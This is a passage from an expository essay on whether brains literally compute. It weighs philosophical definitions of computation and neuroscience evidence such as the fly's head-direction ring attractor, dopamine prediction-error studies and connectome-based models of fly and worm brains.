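You can build a network for almost any truth table in a similar way. For each row that should give 1, add a unit that fires only for that row's inputs, then connect all these units to a final one that fires if any of them does. (The 1943 scheme can't do this for a row in which every input is 0, because its units can't fire without input.) McCulloch and Pitts showed that any logical expression that meets certain conditions describes the behavior of some network.

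Their result applies to idealised units whose wiring, weights and thresholds can be chosen freely. It does not prove that real neurons are threshold units. Real neurons have no shared clock dividing their activity into steps, and how often they fire can matter as much as whether they fire. The result also does not prove that a particular brain contains a circuit for every function, or could acquire one. A fixed network also has only finitely many states, so it needs an outside memory to match a Turing machine with its endless tape.

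However, the result doesn't depend on every detail of the idealisation. McCulloch and Pitts also showed that, for many different assumptions about neurons, a network built on one assumption has a counterpart built on another that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. If real neurons are even roughly like this, cells that switch each other on and off are enough for logic.

### Literally a computer, or nothing like one

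Richards and Lillicrap hold that the brain is literally a computer, and they define a computer as a physical thing that could in theory compute any computable function. They think this is why computer scientists use the word for laptops, quantum computers and devices made of DNA. A broader definition, which counted any physical thing that carries out a computable function, would include a thrown ball, because its path follows a formula. Computer scientists don't call a ball a computer, and the narrower definition excludes it because it can produce only the functions that describe its own flight.

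Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, distinguishes three things people might mean when they say that a bouncing ball computes: that computation is a useful description of the bouncing, that it explains the bouncing, or that the bouncing is nothing but computation. Richards and Lillicrap's argument doesn't depend on any of these ideas, because it is about the range of things a brain could do.

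They give three reasons for thinking that brains meet the narrower definition. First, brains are physical, as nearly all brain scientists accept. Second, a person with a pencil and paper can carry out any program that a laptop can, given enough time and energy. Third, real neural circuits can probably do at least as much as artificial neural networks, which mathematicians have shown can compute any computable function.

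The argument from neural networks is the weakest. The mathematical proofs assume features no brain has, such as units that store numbers with unlimited precision, or as many units as the function needs. Richards and Lillicrap reply that laptops also fall short of the ideal, because their memory is finite. But an engineer can add memory to a laptop without changing how it works, whereas neurons are noisy and nobody can keep making them more precise.

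According to Richards and Lillicrap, scholars outside computer science mostly use "computer" to mean a machine that takes in data and follows a list of instructions one at a time, using symbols held in memory. Brains are not computers in this sense, because they do an enormous number of things at once, spread information across many cells, and constantly act on the world that supplies their input. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the dispute is about words, and that authors should say which definition they are using.

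### Who programs the brain?

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist in Paris, thinks this conclusion hides a real disagreement. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he objects to the phrase "can in theory". For him, a computer is something you can program. An enormous pile of electronic components can in theory compute any computable function, since you could wire some of them into a circuit that computes it. But the pile becomes a computer only when you add machinery that builds the right circuit from a user's instructions.

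To make the exclusive-or network compute "and" instead, for example, someone has to change C's weights to 0 and 1. The network can't change them itself or take an instruction to change them. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, published in 2026 from his book of that name, Brette says that these models depend on the modeller's distinction between the units' activity, which changes as the network runs, and the weights, which stay fixed until the modeller alters them. This makes it natural to call the weights the program. In a brain, the strengths of the synapses are also variables of the system. They change through the brain's own physical processes, and nobody sets them at will.

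He considers what else might program the brain. The genome does not specify individual synaptic weights, and natural selection keeps some random changes without having a goal. Learning doesn't qualify either, because it follows particular rules that limit what it can achieve. For example, a cat cannot reprogram itself to play chess. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the brain is literally a computer, but he thought a separate mind programmed it, and few neuroscientists would accept that today.

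This is a good answer to the argument from neural networks, but it doesn't deal so easily with the clerk who has a pencil and paper. The clerk can carry out a procedure that someone else has written down. Given different instructions, the same clerk computes a different function, and nobody has to rewire the clerk's brain, just as nobody rewires a laptop to install a program. The clerk is therefore not like the pile of components.

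In 2022, Brette largely accepted this. He wrote that educated people might "literally and trivially" be computers, since engineers modelled computers on people who did calculations, but that brains, cats and young children are not. In 2026, he wrote that not even a person can literally be a computer, because people aren't programmable. His earlier position seems easier to defend, because the fact that people can refuse instructions doesn't show that they can't follow them.

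Even so, the example of the clerk is not enough to support Richards and Lillicrap's argument. A clerk who works through a chess program on paper shows that a person can run an algorithm, but not how the clerk's brain recognises the numerals or guides the pencil, which are the abilities an engineer might hope to learn from. The clerk and the paper together form a universal computer, but the clerk's brain may or may not work by computing.

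Brette doubts that the brain works by following a series of instructions. In a blog post, *What is computational neuroscience?*, he describes a box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge. The gauge shows the pressure, which is a function of the amount, temperature and volume of the gas, but the gas follows no instructions to produce that value. Brette also contrasts a row of dominoes, which fall in separate steps, with a tent, which shifts as a whole when pushed. He thinks the brain is more like the tent. A programmer can simulate a tent or a neuron in small time steps, but the real tent or neuron doesn't necessarily change in steps.

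A basic pocket calculator computes even though its user can't program it, so the lack of a programmer doesn't settle whether brains compute. Brette himself notes that philosophers usually ask whether the brain computes rather than whether it is a computer. Answering that question requires a test for computing, and the obvious test is far too easy to pass.

### If brains compute, do rocks?

The obvious test of whether a system computes is whether its states match the steps of a computation. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* shows that this test is easy to pass. If a rock's state in one second stands for 5, its state in the next for 7 and its state in the third for 12, the rock counts as having added 5 and 7.

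The philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this into a formal argument in 1988, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains and criticises. Take a machine that does nothing except alternate between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Call the rock's conditions in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. They all differ, because radiation from outside is always altering the rock slightly. Now define two new states:

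a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇; b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the machine does. The same method works for any machine with a finite number of states and no input. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the period, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program.

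If this is right, "the brain computes" is true but useless. You couldn't explain why people can do arithmetic by saying their brains run an algorithm for addition, because rocks would run it too. The contrast with flight would also disappear, since birds and aeroplanes would compute as much as brains and laptops do.

Chalmers replies that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. Whenever it is in state a, it must move to state b. Putnam's rock fails this test, because if someone had touched it with a warm hand at 12:03, it might have entered a state that is neither a nor b. The system must also have states corresponding to the parts of the program that don't happen to run.

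Chalmers then finds ways to repair Putnam's argument. If the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where you put it, it meets the stricter test for implementing every machine that takes no input. He concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind. But adding input isn't enough either. Suppose a device prints 0 whatever you type, but has a dial and keeps a record of everything typed. By the rules so far, it also carries out a program that checks whether each number is prime and then prints 0 in either case.

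His solution is to describe the machine's state as a list of smaller states, each belonging to a separate region of the physical system. Each region must respond correctly to the others, for every combination of their states. For a rock to run the exclusive-or network, it would need separate regions for x, y, A, B and C. Switching x on would have to turn on A and then C, while leaving B off. Then switching y on as well would have to turn B on and C off. You can't give a rock this structure by relabelling its states.

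In theory, one could still cheat, for example by having each part record the previous states of all the parts. But even with only three parts, the system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers leaves open how to exclude such systems in principle. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

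*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every such physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a running program for a limited time. Chalmers can accept that and still deny that a matching sequence is enough to run the program. It is hard to see why things that never happened should affect whether a system is conscious, but they clearly affect whether it is intelligent. A word processor, for example, would be useless if it couldn't also have responded to keys you didn't press.

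Searle anticipated this kind of reply. He allowed that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0. He compared it to finding a natural object shaped like a chair, which functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one.

He is partly right. Some circuits output a high voltage only when both of their inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1, such a circuit computes "and". If low voltage stands for 1, the same circuit computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. But relabelling the voltages can't make it compute "exclusive or", because the circuit gives the same output for three of the four pairs of inputs and "exclusive or" doesn't. So an observer has some choice about how to describe the circuit, but the physics limits that choice.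 This fits Chalmers's view that one system can carry out several computations and that which ones it carries out is an objective matter.

### Digital, analog or neither

You can't tell from the wiring alone whether a circuit computes "and" or "or". Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, looks at what the states represent. On his account, a system computes when a mechanism manipulates representations by responding to and changing only the physical property that does the representing. A digital circuit might represent 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. A mechanism that changes those voltages in the right way is computing, but heating the circuit with a hair dryer isn't, because the temperature doesn't represent anything.

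An analog computer uses the size of one quantity to represent the size of another, as a slide rule does with lengths. It could represent 86, for example, by putting 86 volts on a single component. People who did calculations for a living in Turing's time used slide rules as well as written digits. Maley therefore thinks that something can compute without being universal, which Richards and Lillicrap require, or programmable, which Brette requires.

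Maley believes that brains meet his test. In one example, a moth's ear fires faster as the calls of a hunting bat get louder, and the moth's neurons use the firing rate to trigger either a turn away or violent evasive action. He counts this as analog computation because the rate represents the loudness. His claim about brains could be false, because a brain that had no representations, or didn't manipulate them in this way, would not compute. But the test is only as clear as the word "representation", and Maley acknowledges that neuroscientists may disagree about what counts as one.

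The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini instead defines a computing system by its function. In his 2015 book *Physical Computation*, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule that would apply equally well to states made of something else. A heart doesn't compute, because its function is to pump blood, and a rule that applied equally well to other materials wouldn't describe that function. A rock doesn't compute either, because it has no function. Piccinini's definition is broader than Maley's in one respect, because it doesn't require the states to represent anything.

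Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is its own kind of computation, neither digital nor analog. A digital computer works on strings of symbols, each with a definite place in the string. Neurons send separate pulses, but no clock assigns each pulse to a place, and what usually matters is their rate and timing. An analog computer, as Piccinini and Bahar use the term, works on quantities that vary smoothly, and a series of separate pulses isn't such a quantity.

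The disagreement with Maley is partly about the word "analog", which he also uses for quantities that change in jumps. On both views, the brain is probably not a digital computer.

This could make the transfer claim harder to defend. Maley suggests that, in analog computation, Marr's middle level may not be separate from the physical level. A slide rule multiplies two numbers by placing lengths proportional to their logarithms end to end, since log a + log b = log ab. You could program a laptop to get the same answer, but the slide rule has no series of steps to copy, because all it does is slide one length along another. If a pigeon's brain finds the way home like that, there may be no step-by-step procedure for a neuroscientist to write down. A programmer could still use equations to approximate what the brain does, although that might take much more computing.

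### A useful analogy

In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta considers the comparison between brains and computers an analogy, and thinks people are wrong to suppose that it must be either literally true or a mere metaphor. In her view, the similarities depend partly on what scientists want to know and which techniques they use. Suppose researchers compare part of a monkey's visual system with an artificial neural network that classifies images. On the literal view, the monkey's brain carries out a definite computation, which the researchers are trying to discover. Chirimuuta thinks the pattern they find is an idealisation that fits both systems, and that the brain and the network needn't share it independently of the research.

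She says the analogy is useful because it simplifies the brain. Scientists can separate the features that process information from those that merely keep cells alive, and ignore the second group. They can do this without first settling what makes a physical system a computer, so they don't have to worry about Putnam's rock. But she suggests that the ignored details might help to explain consciousness, or learning from a single example, which was then difficult for AI programs. The second suggestion now looks weaker, because language models can pick up many tasks from one or two examples in a prompt without those biological details.

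Richmond also thinks that neuroscientists can use computational ideas without deciding whether the brain is a computer. Physicists describe moving bodies with calculus without supposing that the bodies do calculus. Hospital teams have borrowed methods from Formula 1 pit crews for handing patients over after surgery, even though caring for a patient is different from servicing a car. Computer science similarly gives neuroscientists a good language for describing how the parts of a brain affect one another.

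### What the definitions imply for AI

| What "computer" or "computes" means | Does the brain qualify? | Which claims about AI it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Able in theory to compute any computable function | Yes, at least with pencil and paper | None without another premise |
| Works like a laptop | No | None |
| Accepts programs from outside | A person can follow instructions; the brain's own processes probably don't qualify | None |
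| Has states that someone can match to the steps of a computation | Yes, but so does a rock | None |
| Has parts with the right pattern of cause and effect | Yes, for some computations | The possibility claim, if intelligence depends on that pattern; some help for the scale claim |
| Manipulates representations, or has the function of transforming states by a rule | Probably | The possibility claim, if a digital machine can approximate the process; the transfer claim, if researchers can find a usable method |
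| Is usefully like a computer | Yes, for some purposes | The transfer claim, case by case |

The first row may be surprising, since the brain is most clearly a computer in that sense. But if a brain can carry out any algorithm, this shows that people can do whatever computers do, given enough time. The possibility claim requires the reverse, that computers can do whatever brains do. That conclusion needs the further premise that an algorithm can compute or closely approximate everything the brain does to produce intelligence. Richards and Lillicrap point out that nobody has convincingly shown a brain solving a problem that no algorithm can solve. This is a reason to accept the premise, but it would be just as good a reason if people couldn't follow written instructions.

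Chalmers comes closer to supporting the possibility claim. If intelligence depends on the pattern of cause and effect among the brain's parts, then a machine with the same pattern would be intelligent too. He says it is plausible but not obvious that a description in terms of separate states captures everything that matters, because the brain's organisation might be continuous or even impossible to compute. His account also identifies what to count for the scale claim, which is the parts and how often they change, but the total depends on whether you treat a whole neuron as one part or as thousands.

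Brette's objection doesn't refute the possibility claim, because a programmer might reproduce what a brain does even if nobody programmed the brain. It is more of a problem for the transfer claim, because if the brain runs no algorithms, engineers have none to copy. They might still learn something from the brain's wiring or from how its synapses change.

None of the definitions supports the necessity claim, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, a network can compute exclusive or without A and B. One unit fires when x is on and y is off, another fires when y is on and x is off, and both connect to an output unit that fires if either does. This network gives the same output as the earlier one for every pair of inputs, but no unit in it detects that both inputs are on.

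## What is the evidence that neural circuits compute?

The best evidence comes from cases in which someone first described a computation, other people then found a circuit that carries it out, and an experiment on the circuit changed the result as the description predicted. The order matters because researchers who describe the computation only after seeing the recordings can usually find one that fits, much as Putnam could match a rock to a program. Without a circuit, the computation may be only a convenient summary of behaviour, like the formula for a thrown ball's path. The experiment is needed to distinguish cells that carry out the computation from cells whose activity merely tracks it. Few cases meet all three conditions, but the fly's sense of direction comes close.

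### How a ring of cells can hold a direction

In the 1980s James Ranck found cells in the rat brain that fire only when the rat's head points in a particular direction. They keep firing this way in the dark, so the brain must store the direction and update it as the animal turns. In the mid-1990s several theorists, including William Skaggs and Kechen Zhang, proposed a network that could do both, now known as a ring attractor.

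The cells can be pictured in a circle, one for each direction. Each cell excites itself and its neighbours, which keeps a bump of activity going, and inhibits the whole ring, which stops the bump from spreading. Versions of the model differ, but according to *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* they share one principle: a stable bump of activity represents the current direction, signals about turning move it round the ring, and landmarks anchor it to a learned position.

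A toy version with eight cells, one for each main point of the compass, shows how this works. At each step, every active cell sends +2 to itself and to its two neighbours, and −1 to all eight cells. A cell fires at the next step if its total is at least 1. Suppose the cells for north, north-east and east are active:

| Cell | Active cells among itself and its neighbours | Total | Fires next? |
|---|---|---|---|
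| North | 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Yes |
| North-east | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Yes |
| East | 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Yes |
| South-east, north-west | 1 each | 2 − 3 = −1 | No |
| South, south-west, west | 0 each | 0 − 3 = −3 | No |

The same three cells fire again, so the ring keeps pointing north-east without any outside input. If the south-west cell also fires by accident, the extra inhibition silences every cell except the north-east one. One step later, the usual three cells are firing again.

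A second set of cells, active only during right turns, moves the bump. For each active cell in the ring, this set sends +2 to the cell one place clockwise. South-east now gets −1 + 2 = 1 and fires. With four cells active, the inhibition rises to −4, so north gets 4 − 4 = 0 and stops firing. The bump is now centred on east. If the turning signal stops at this point, the bump stays there.

In effect, the ring adds up turns:

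heading now = starting heading + sum of (turning speed × time)

This is a computation in the broad sense used earlier, because the position of the bump stands for a direction and changes by a rule. The toy model can represent only eight directions, but cells in the full models can be partly active, so the bump can rest between cells. A recent theoretical paper, *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, argues that even a handful of neurons can do this accurately.

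### The compass in the fly's brain

The theorists had rats in mind, but nobody has yet measured how a mammal's direction cells connect to one another. The best test came from fruit flies. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that moved as it turned. They had genetically altered certain neurons to glow when active. In the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain, they saw a single bump of activity that moved round the ring as the fly turned. The bump stayed in place when the fly stood still, and in darkness it continued to follow the fly's turns, although errors built up.

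*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists further signs of a ring attractor in these recordings. The bump locked onto one of two competing landmarks and only occasionally switched to the other. When a landmark moved, the bump slid or jumped to a new position.

These are observations, and a bump could follow the fly's heading without being the brain's record of it. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues, working with Jayaraman, used a laser to switch on neurons elsewhere in the ring of a tethered, flying fly. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. The new bump remained after they turned the laser off, and it moved as a natural one would. The model predicts this, because a ring with broad inhibition can hold only one bump and doesn't record where it came from. In 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues shifted the bump in flies that were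 walking on a steady course. The flies turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position, so they do use it to steer.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) identified neurons that act like the turning cells in the toy model. They respond both to the fly's heading and to turns in one direction, and their connections to the compass neurons can move the bump when the fly turns in darkness. A 2020 electron-microscope study of the wiring then found the arrangements that theorists had proposed for keeping the bump, shifting it and tying it to landmarks, along with extra loops that nobody had predicted.

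Some of the agreement between models and flies is weaker evidence. In *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, the simulated bump is 82.7° wide with one landmark in view, compared with 82.3° in Seelig and Jayaraman's flies, but the modellers chose the connection strengths to match the measured width. The false bump is much better evidence because nobody adjusted the theory to fit it.

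Locusts have a head direction circuit similar to the fly's but with different wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled both circuits and found that either can work as a ring attractor. The fly's responds faster when the animal turns, and the locust's tolerates more noise. This is a good example of Marr's middle level, the algorithm, because both circuits can run much the same procedure and a laptop can run it too. Roboticists have built navigation systems inspired by mammalian direction cells. So the transfer claim holds in at least this small case, although tracking direction is much simpler than general intelligence.

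### Dopamine and reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is roughly the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They took the formula from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science concerned with learning by trial and error:

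δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the error and r is the reward that arrives as the animal passes from one situation to the next. V(now) is the future reward it expected from the first situation, and V(next) is what it expects from the second. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the learner raises V(now) by a fraction of δ; if δ is negative, it lowers V(now).

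Suppose a monkey sees a light and a moment later gets juice worth 1. For simplicity, γ is 1. V(light) starts at 0, and each trial corrects it by half of the error. The light comes at unpredictable times, so just before it the monkey expects nothing, and the error when the light comes on is 0 + V(light) − 0, or V(light). When the juice arrives, nothing more is due, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(light).

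| Trial | V(light) | δ at the light | δ when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed the same pattern. Before training, the dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue and didn't react to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. No event outside the monkey's head triggered that drop, so it requires some record of what the monkey expected and when.

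Computer scientists had developed the formula in the 1980s for their own purposes, not to fit neurons. But Schultz had made many of the recordings before anyone applied the formula to them, so this was partly an explanation after the fact. Later experiments were stricter tests. In one from 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then added a second cue. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because they already expect the sugar and the error is close to zero. When the researchers artificially triggered dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, as they should if dopamine acts as δ.

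The reward in the formula has to be the reward's value to the animal at the time. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then offered them a choice. Dopamine release fell for the reward they had filled up on. When that reward was food, release rose for sugar solution.

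Other results fit less well. *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* cites some experiments in which dopamine release moved from the reward to the cue as animals learned, and others in which it continued at both. The authors suggest that the result may depend on the task and the exact brain region.

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues put forward a rival account. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to find out what usually came before it. An animal that knows how often a light preceded juice can work out how often juice will follow a light:

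P(juice after light) = P(light before juice) × (rate of juice ÷ rate of lights)

If a light precedes every delivery of juice but lights are four times as common as juice, juice follows a light a quarter of the time. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues tested cases in which the two accounts make different predictions. In one, mice received sugar water at random times with no cue. They argued that a prediction error should shrink over time, but the dopamine response grew.

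Supporters of prediction error have replied. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The mice's dopamine response to the original cue fell when these rewards came without warning, but not when a separate cue came before them. The researchers found that Jeong's model could not explain this, whereas the prediction-error formula could, provided it treated the wait between trials as a situation with its own value. The dispute is hard to settle because the formula makes no predictions until someone decides which situations the animal tells apart, and a different choice can often make it fit the results.

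In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which dopamine rises gradually as a reward approaches. They found these ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials, and both accounts will have to explain this.

Both sides think dopamine neurons take part in a computation about rewards, but they disagree about which computation. The case is therefore good evidence that neural circuits compute, but weaker evidence for any particular algorithm. This is a problem for the transfer claim, because an engineer who wants to copy the brain's method needs to know which algorithm the brain uses.

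### Predicting activity from a wiring map

If neural circuits compute through their connections, a map of those connections should help predict what individual cells do. In 2024, two groups tested this with maps of the fruit fly's brain.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, laid out according to the map of the fly's wiring. The map doesn't show how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network to judge movement in video clips, using the methods AI engineers use and no recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions and compared the simulated neurons with measurements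 from 26 earlier studies.

Some of the fly's visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 types, and the median prediction across the trained networks was correct for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons, which respond to movement in one direction, and correctly predicted that the cells providing their input have no such preference.

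The most informative part is the comparison with untrained networks, which had the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers. These networks still did well on brightness and dimness, so assuming that the circuit computes motion contributed little to those 32 correct answers. But they did badly on direction. To predict direction, the researchers had to assume that the circuit's job is to detect movement, and this assumption gave them correct information about individual cells. That would be hard to explain if motion detection were only a loose description of what the circuit does.

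Training on the task did not always give the model's neurons the correct responses. For one type of T4 neuron, some versions of the model correctly preferred upward movement, while others preferred downward movement. The upward group did only slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316. The best single version also got the response of a cell type called Tm4 wrong. The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond), and it is based on the assumption that the circuit performs a single task.

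In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 neurons across the fly's brain without training the model. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, 7 millivolts above its resting level. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and its sign depends on the chemical that the sending neuron is thought to release. The researchers chose only one number freely, the effect of a single synapse.

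When the researchers switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. The researchers tested 164 of the model's predictions on real flies, and 91% were correct.

That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. In 106 of the tests, the researchers used light to switch on one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. For most types it didn't, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them. The model was right about 101. Its success is clearer where it predicted movement. Of the 11 types it named, 10 moved the proboscis, although it missed 4 others that did. On the remaining tests, its accuracy was 84%.

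The model's best results are the surprising ones. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, cannot overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed these predictions. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would not excite a cell they connect to directly. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the signal.

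Shiu's model supports the idea that a brain has a definite pattern of cause and effect among its parts, which Chalmers's account of computation requires. It is weaker evidence that anything in the fly represents sugar, since an engineer could make similar predictions about a network of water pipes. Its simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so the model can't show what happens when one inhibitory neuron silences another that is normally active. That may be why it made a wrong prediction about a cell type called Phantom.

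In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) has since used the fly's wiring to predict that six types of visual neuron help the fly recognise shapes. Nobody had already established this from recordings, so it should be a good test of how much we can learn about neurons' function from their wiring.

### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that certainly computes. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a perfect wiring map and could record everything.

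The researchers first disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. The remaining 385 transistors mattered to some games and not others, because they belong to parts such as adders, which the games use differently. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

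They also looked for transistors that responded to particular features, as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges. Several switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although none had any direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, but these were by-products. A statistical search for influence between areas found some real connections and missed others. The analysis that came closest to finding the chip's design picked up its clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but neither it nor the other analyses would have told anyone how the chip works.

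Since the chip does compute, the experiment isn't evidence against computation in brains. It shows that these methods can miss an algorithm even with perfect data. It also weakens some popular evidence that brains compute, because a neuron that responds reliably to something may have as little to do with it as those transistors had with brightness.

Jonas and Kording's result is less worrying for the fly's compass, because researchers had a specific mechanism in mind before they looked. Jonas and Kording say that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if someone could first think of it. They also admit that their damage tests might have been more useful if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. Their result is most worrying for the parts of the brain that matter most to AGI, such as those involved in planning and language, because we have few precise proposals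 to test there.

### Signals outside the wiring map

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have known its wiring longer than any other animal's. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well that wiring predicts the signals that pass between neurons (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They used light to switch on one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 met their strict standard for a signal passing from one neuron to the other.

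Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, but a simulation based on the wiring predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have (R² below zero). Adjusting the strength and sign of the connections to fit the measurements helped, but the agreement was still poor.

One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells they aren't directly connected to. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet switching it on excited several neurons that should have stayed quiet, based on the wiring. When the researchers repeated the experiment on mutant worms that can't release these chemicals properly, the responses shrank or vanished. They identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, sometimes in less than a second.

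The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The worms were held still and carried extra genes that made them sluggish. The simulation also relied on guesses about how fast neurons respond, and wrong guesses would make the wiring look less informative than it is. A later paper, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fits a model to the same kind of recordings while keeping to the known wiring. The Transmitter reports that the worm's activity can be predicted from the wiring after all, though in a complicated way, because "most signaling is happening along the wires", according to Andrew Leifer, who led both projects.

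However, *Network architecture of neural signaling in C. elegans*, a conference abstract, sorts the worm's neurons into six groups according to the signals they exchange, and these groups don't match those in the wiring. The introduction to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

By most of the definitions discussed earlier, a signal can be part of a computation whether it travels along a fibre or through fluid, as long as it changes other cells in a regular way. Drifting chemicals are therefore not evidence against computation, but the worm results do count against the narrower idea that you can work out a brain's computation from its wiring map. The fly model has the same problem. It failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding on sugar, and when Shiu and colleagues blocked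 a gene that neurons need to make certain signalling chemicals, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

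## How alike are brains and artificial neural networks?

Many features of brains, such as the chemicals that drift between a worm's neurons, have no counterpart in an ordinary artificial neural network. Brains and artificial networks probably also learn differently. Yet when researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network trained on photographs, they can predict much of the monkey's brain activity from the network's. Listing the differences is easier than determining which of them change the method of computation rather than just the parts that carry it out.

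| | Brain | Artificial neural network | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Running a body as well as seeing, speaking and planning | Whatever the developers train it to do | Problem |
| Unit | Neuron whose branches process signals before combining them | Weighted sum and a fixed function | Mostly physical |
| Signal | Brief pulses | A number at each step | Physical if only the rate matters, method if timing does |
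| Chemical modulation | Changes how whole groups of cells respond | Usually none | Method |
| Glial cells | Exchange signals with neurons | None | Unknown |
| Memory | In the synapses that pass the signals | In memory chips, apart from the processor | Physical |
| When it learns | Throughout life | Mostly before release | Method |
| How it learns | Disputed | Backpropagation | Method |

### One neuron, seven layers

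A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs in one step. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, receives signals at thousands of synapses spread over branching fibres called dendrites. Neighbouring signals on a dendrite can strengthen one another before the cell body combines them.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict the milliseconds in which it would fire. As a check, they did the same with a textbook neuron that only sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated the textbook neuron almost perfectly, but the simulated cortical neuron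 required seven layers, each with 128 channels (roughly, 128 kinds of unit). Given one millisecond in which the simulated neuron fired and one in which it didn't, this larger network assigned the first a higher chance of firing about 99% of the time. Most of the complexity came from one type of synaptic receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage around it and therefore on the activity of nearby synapses.

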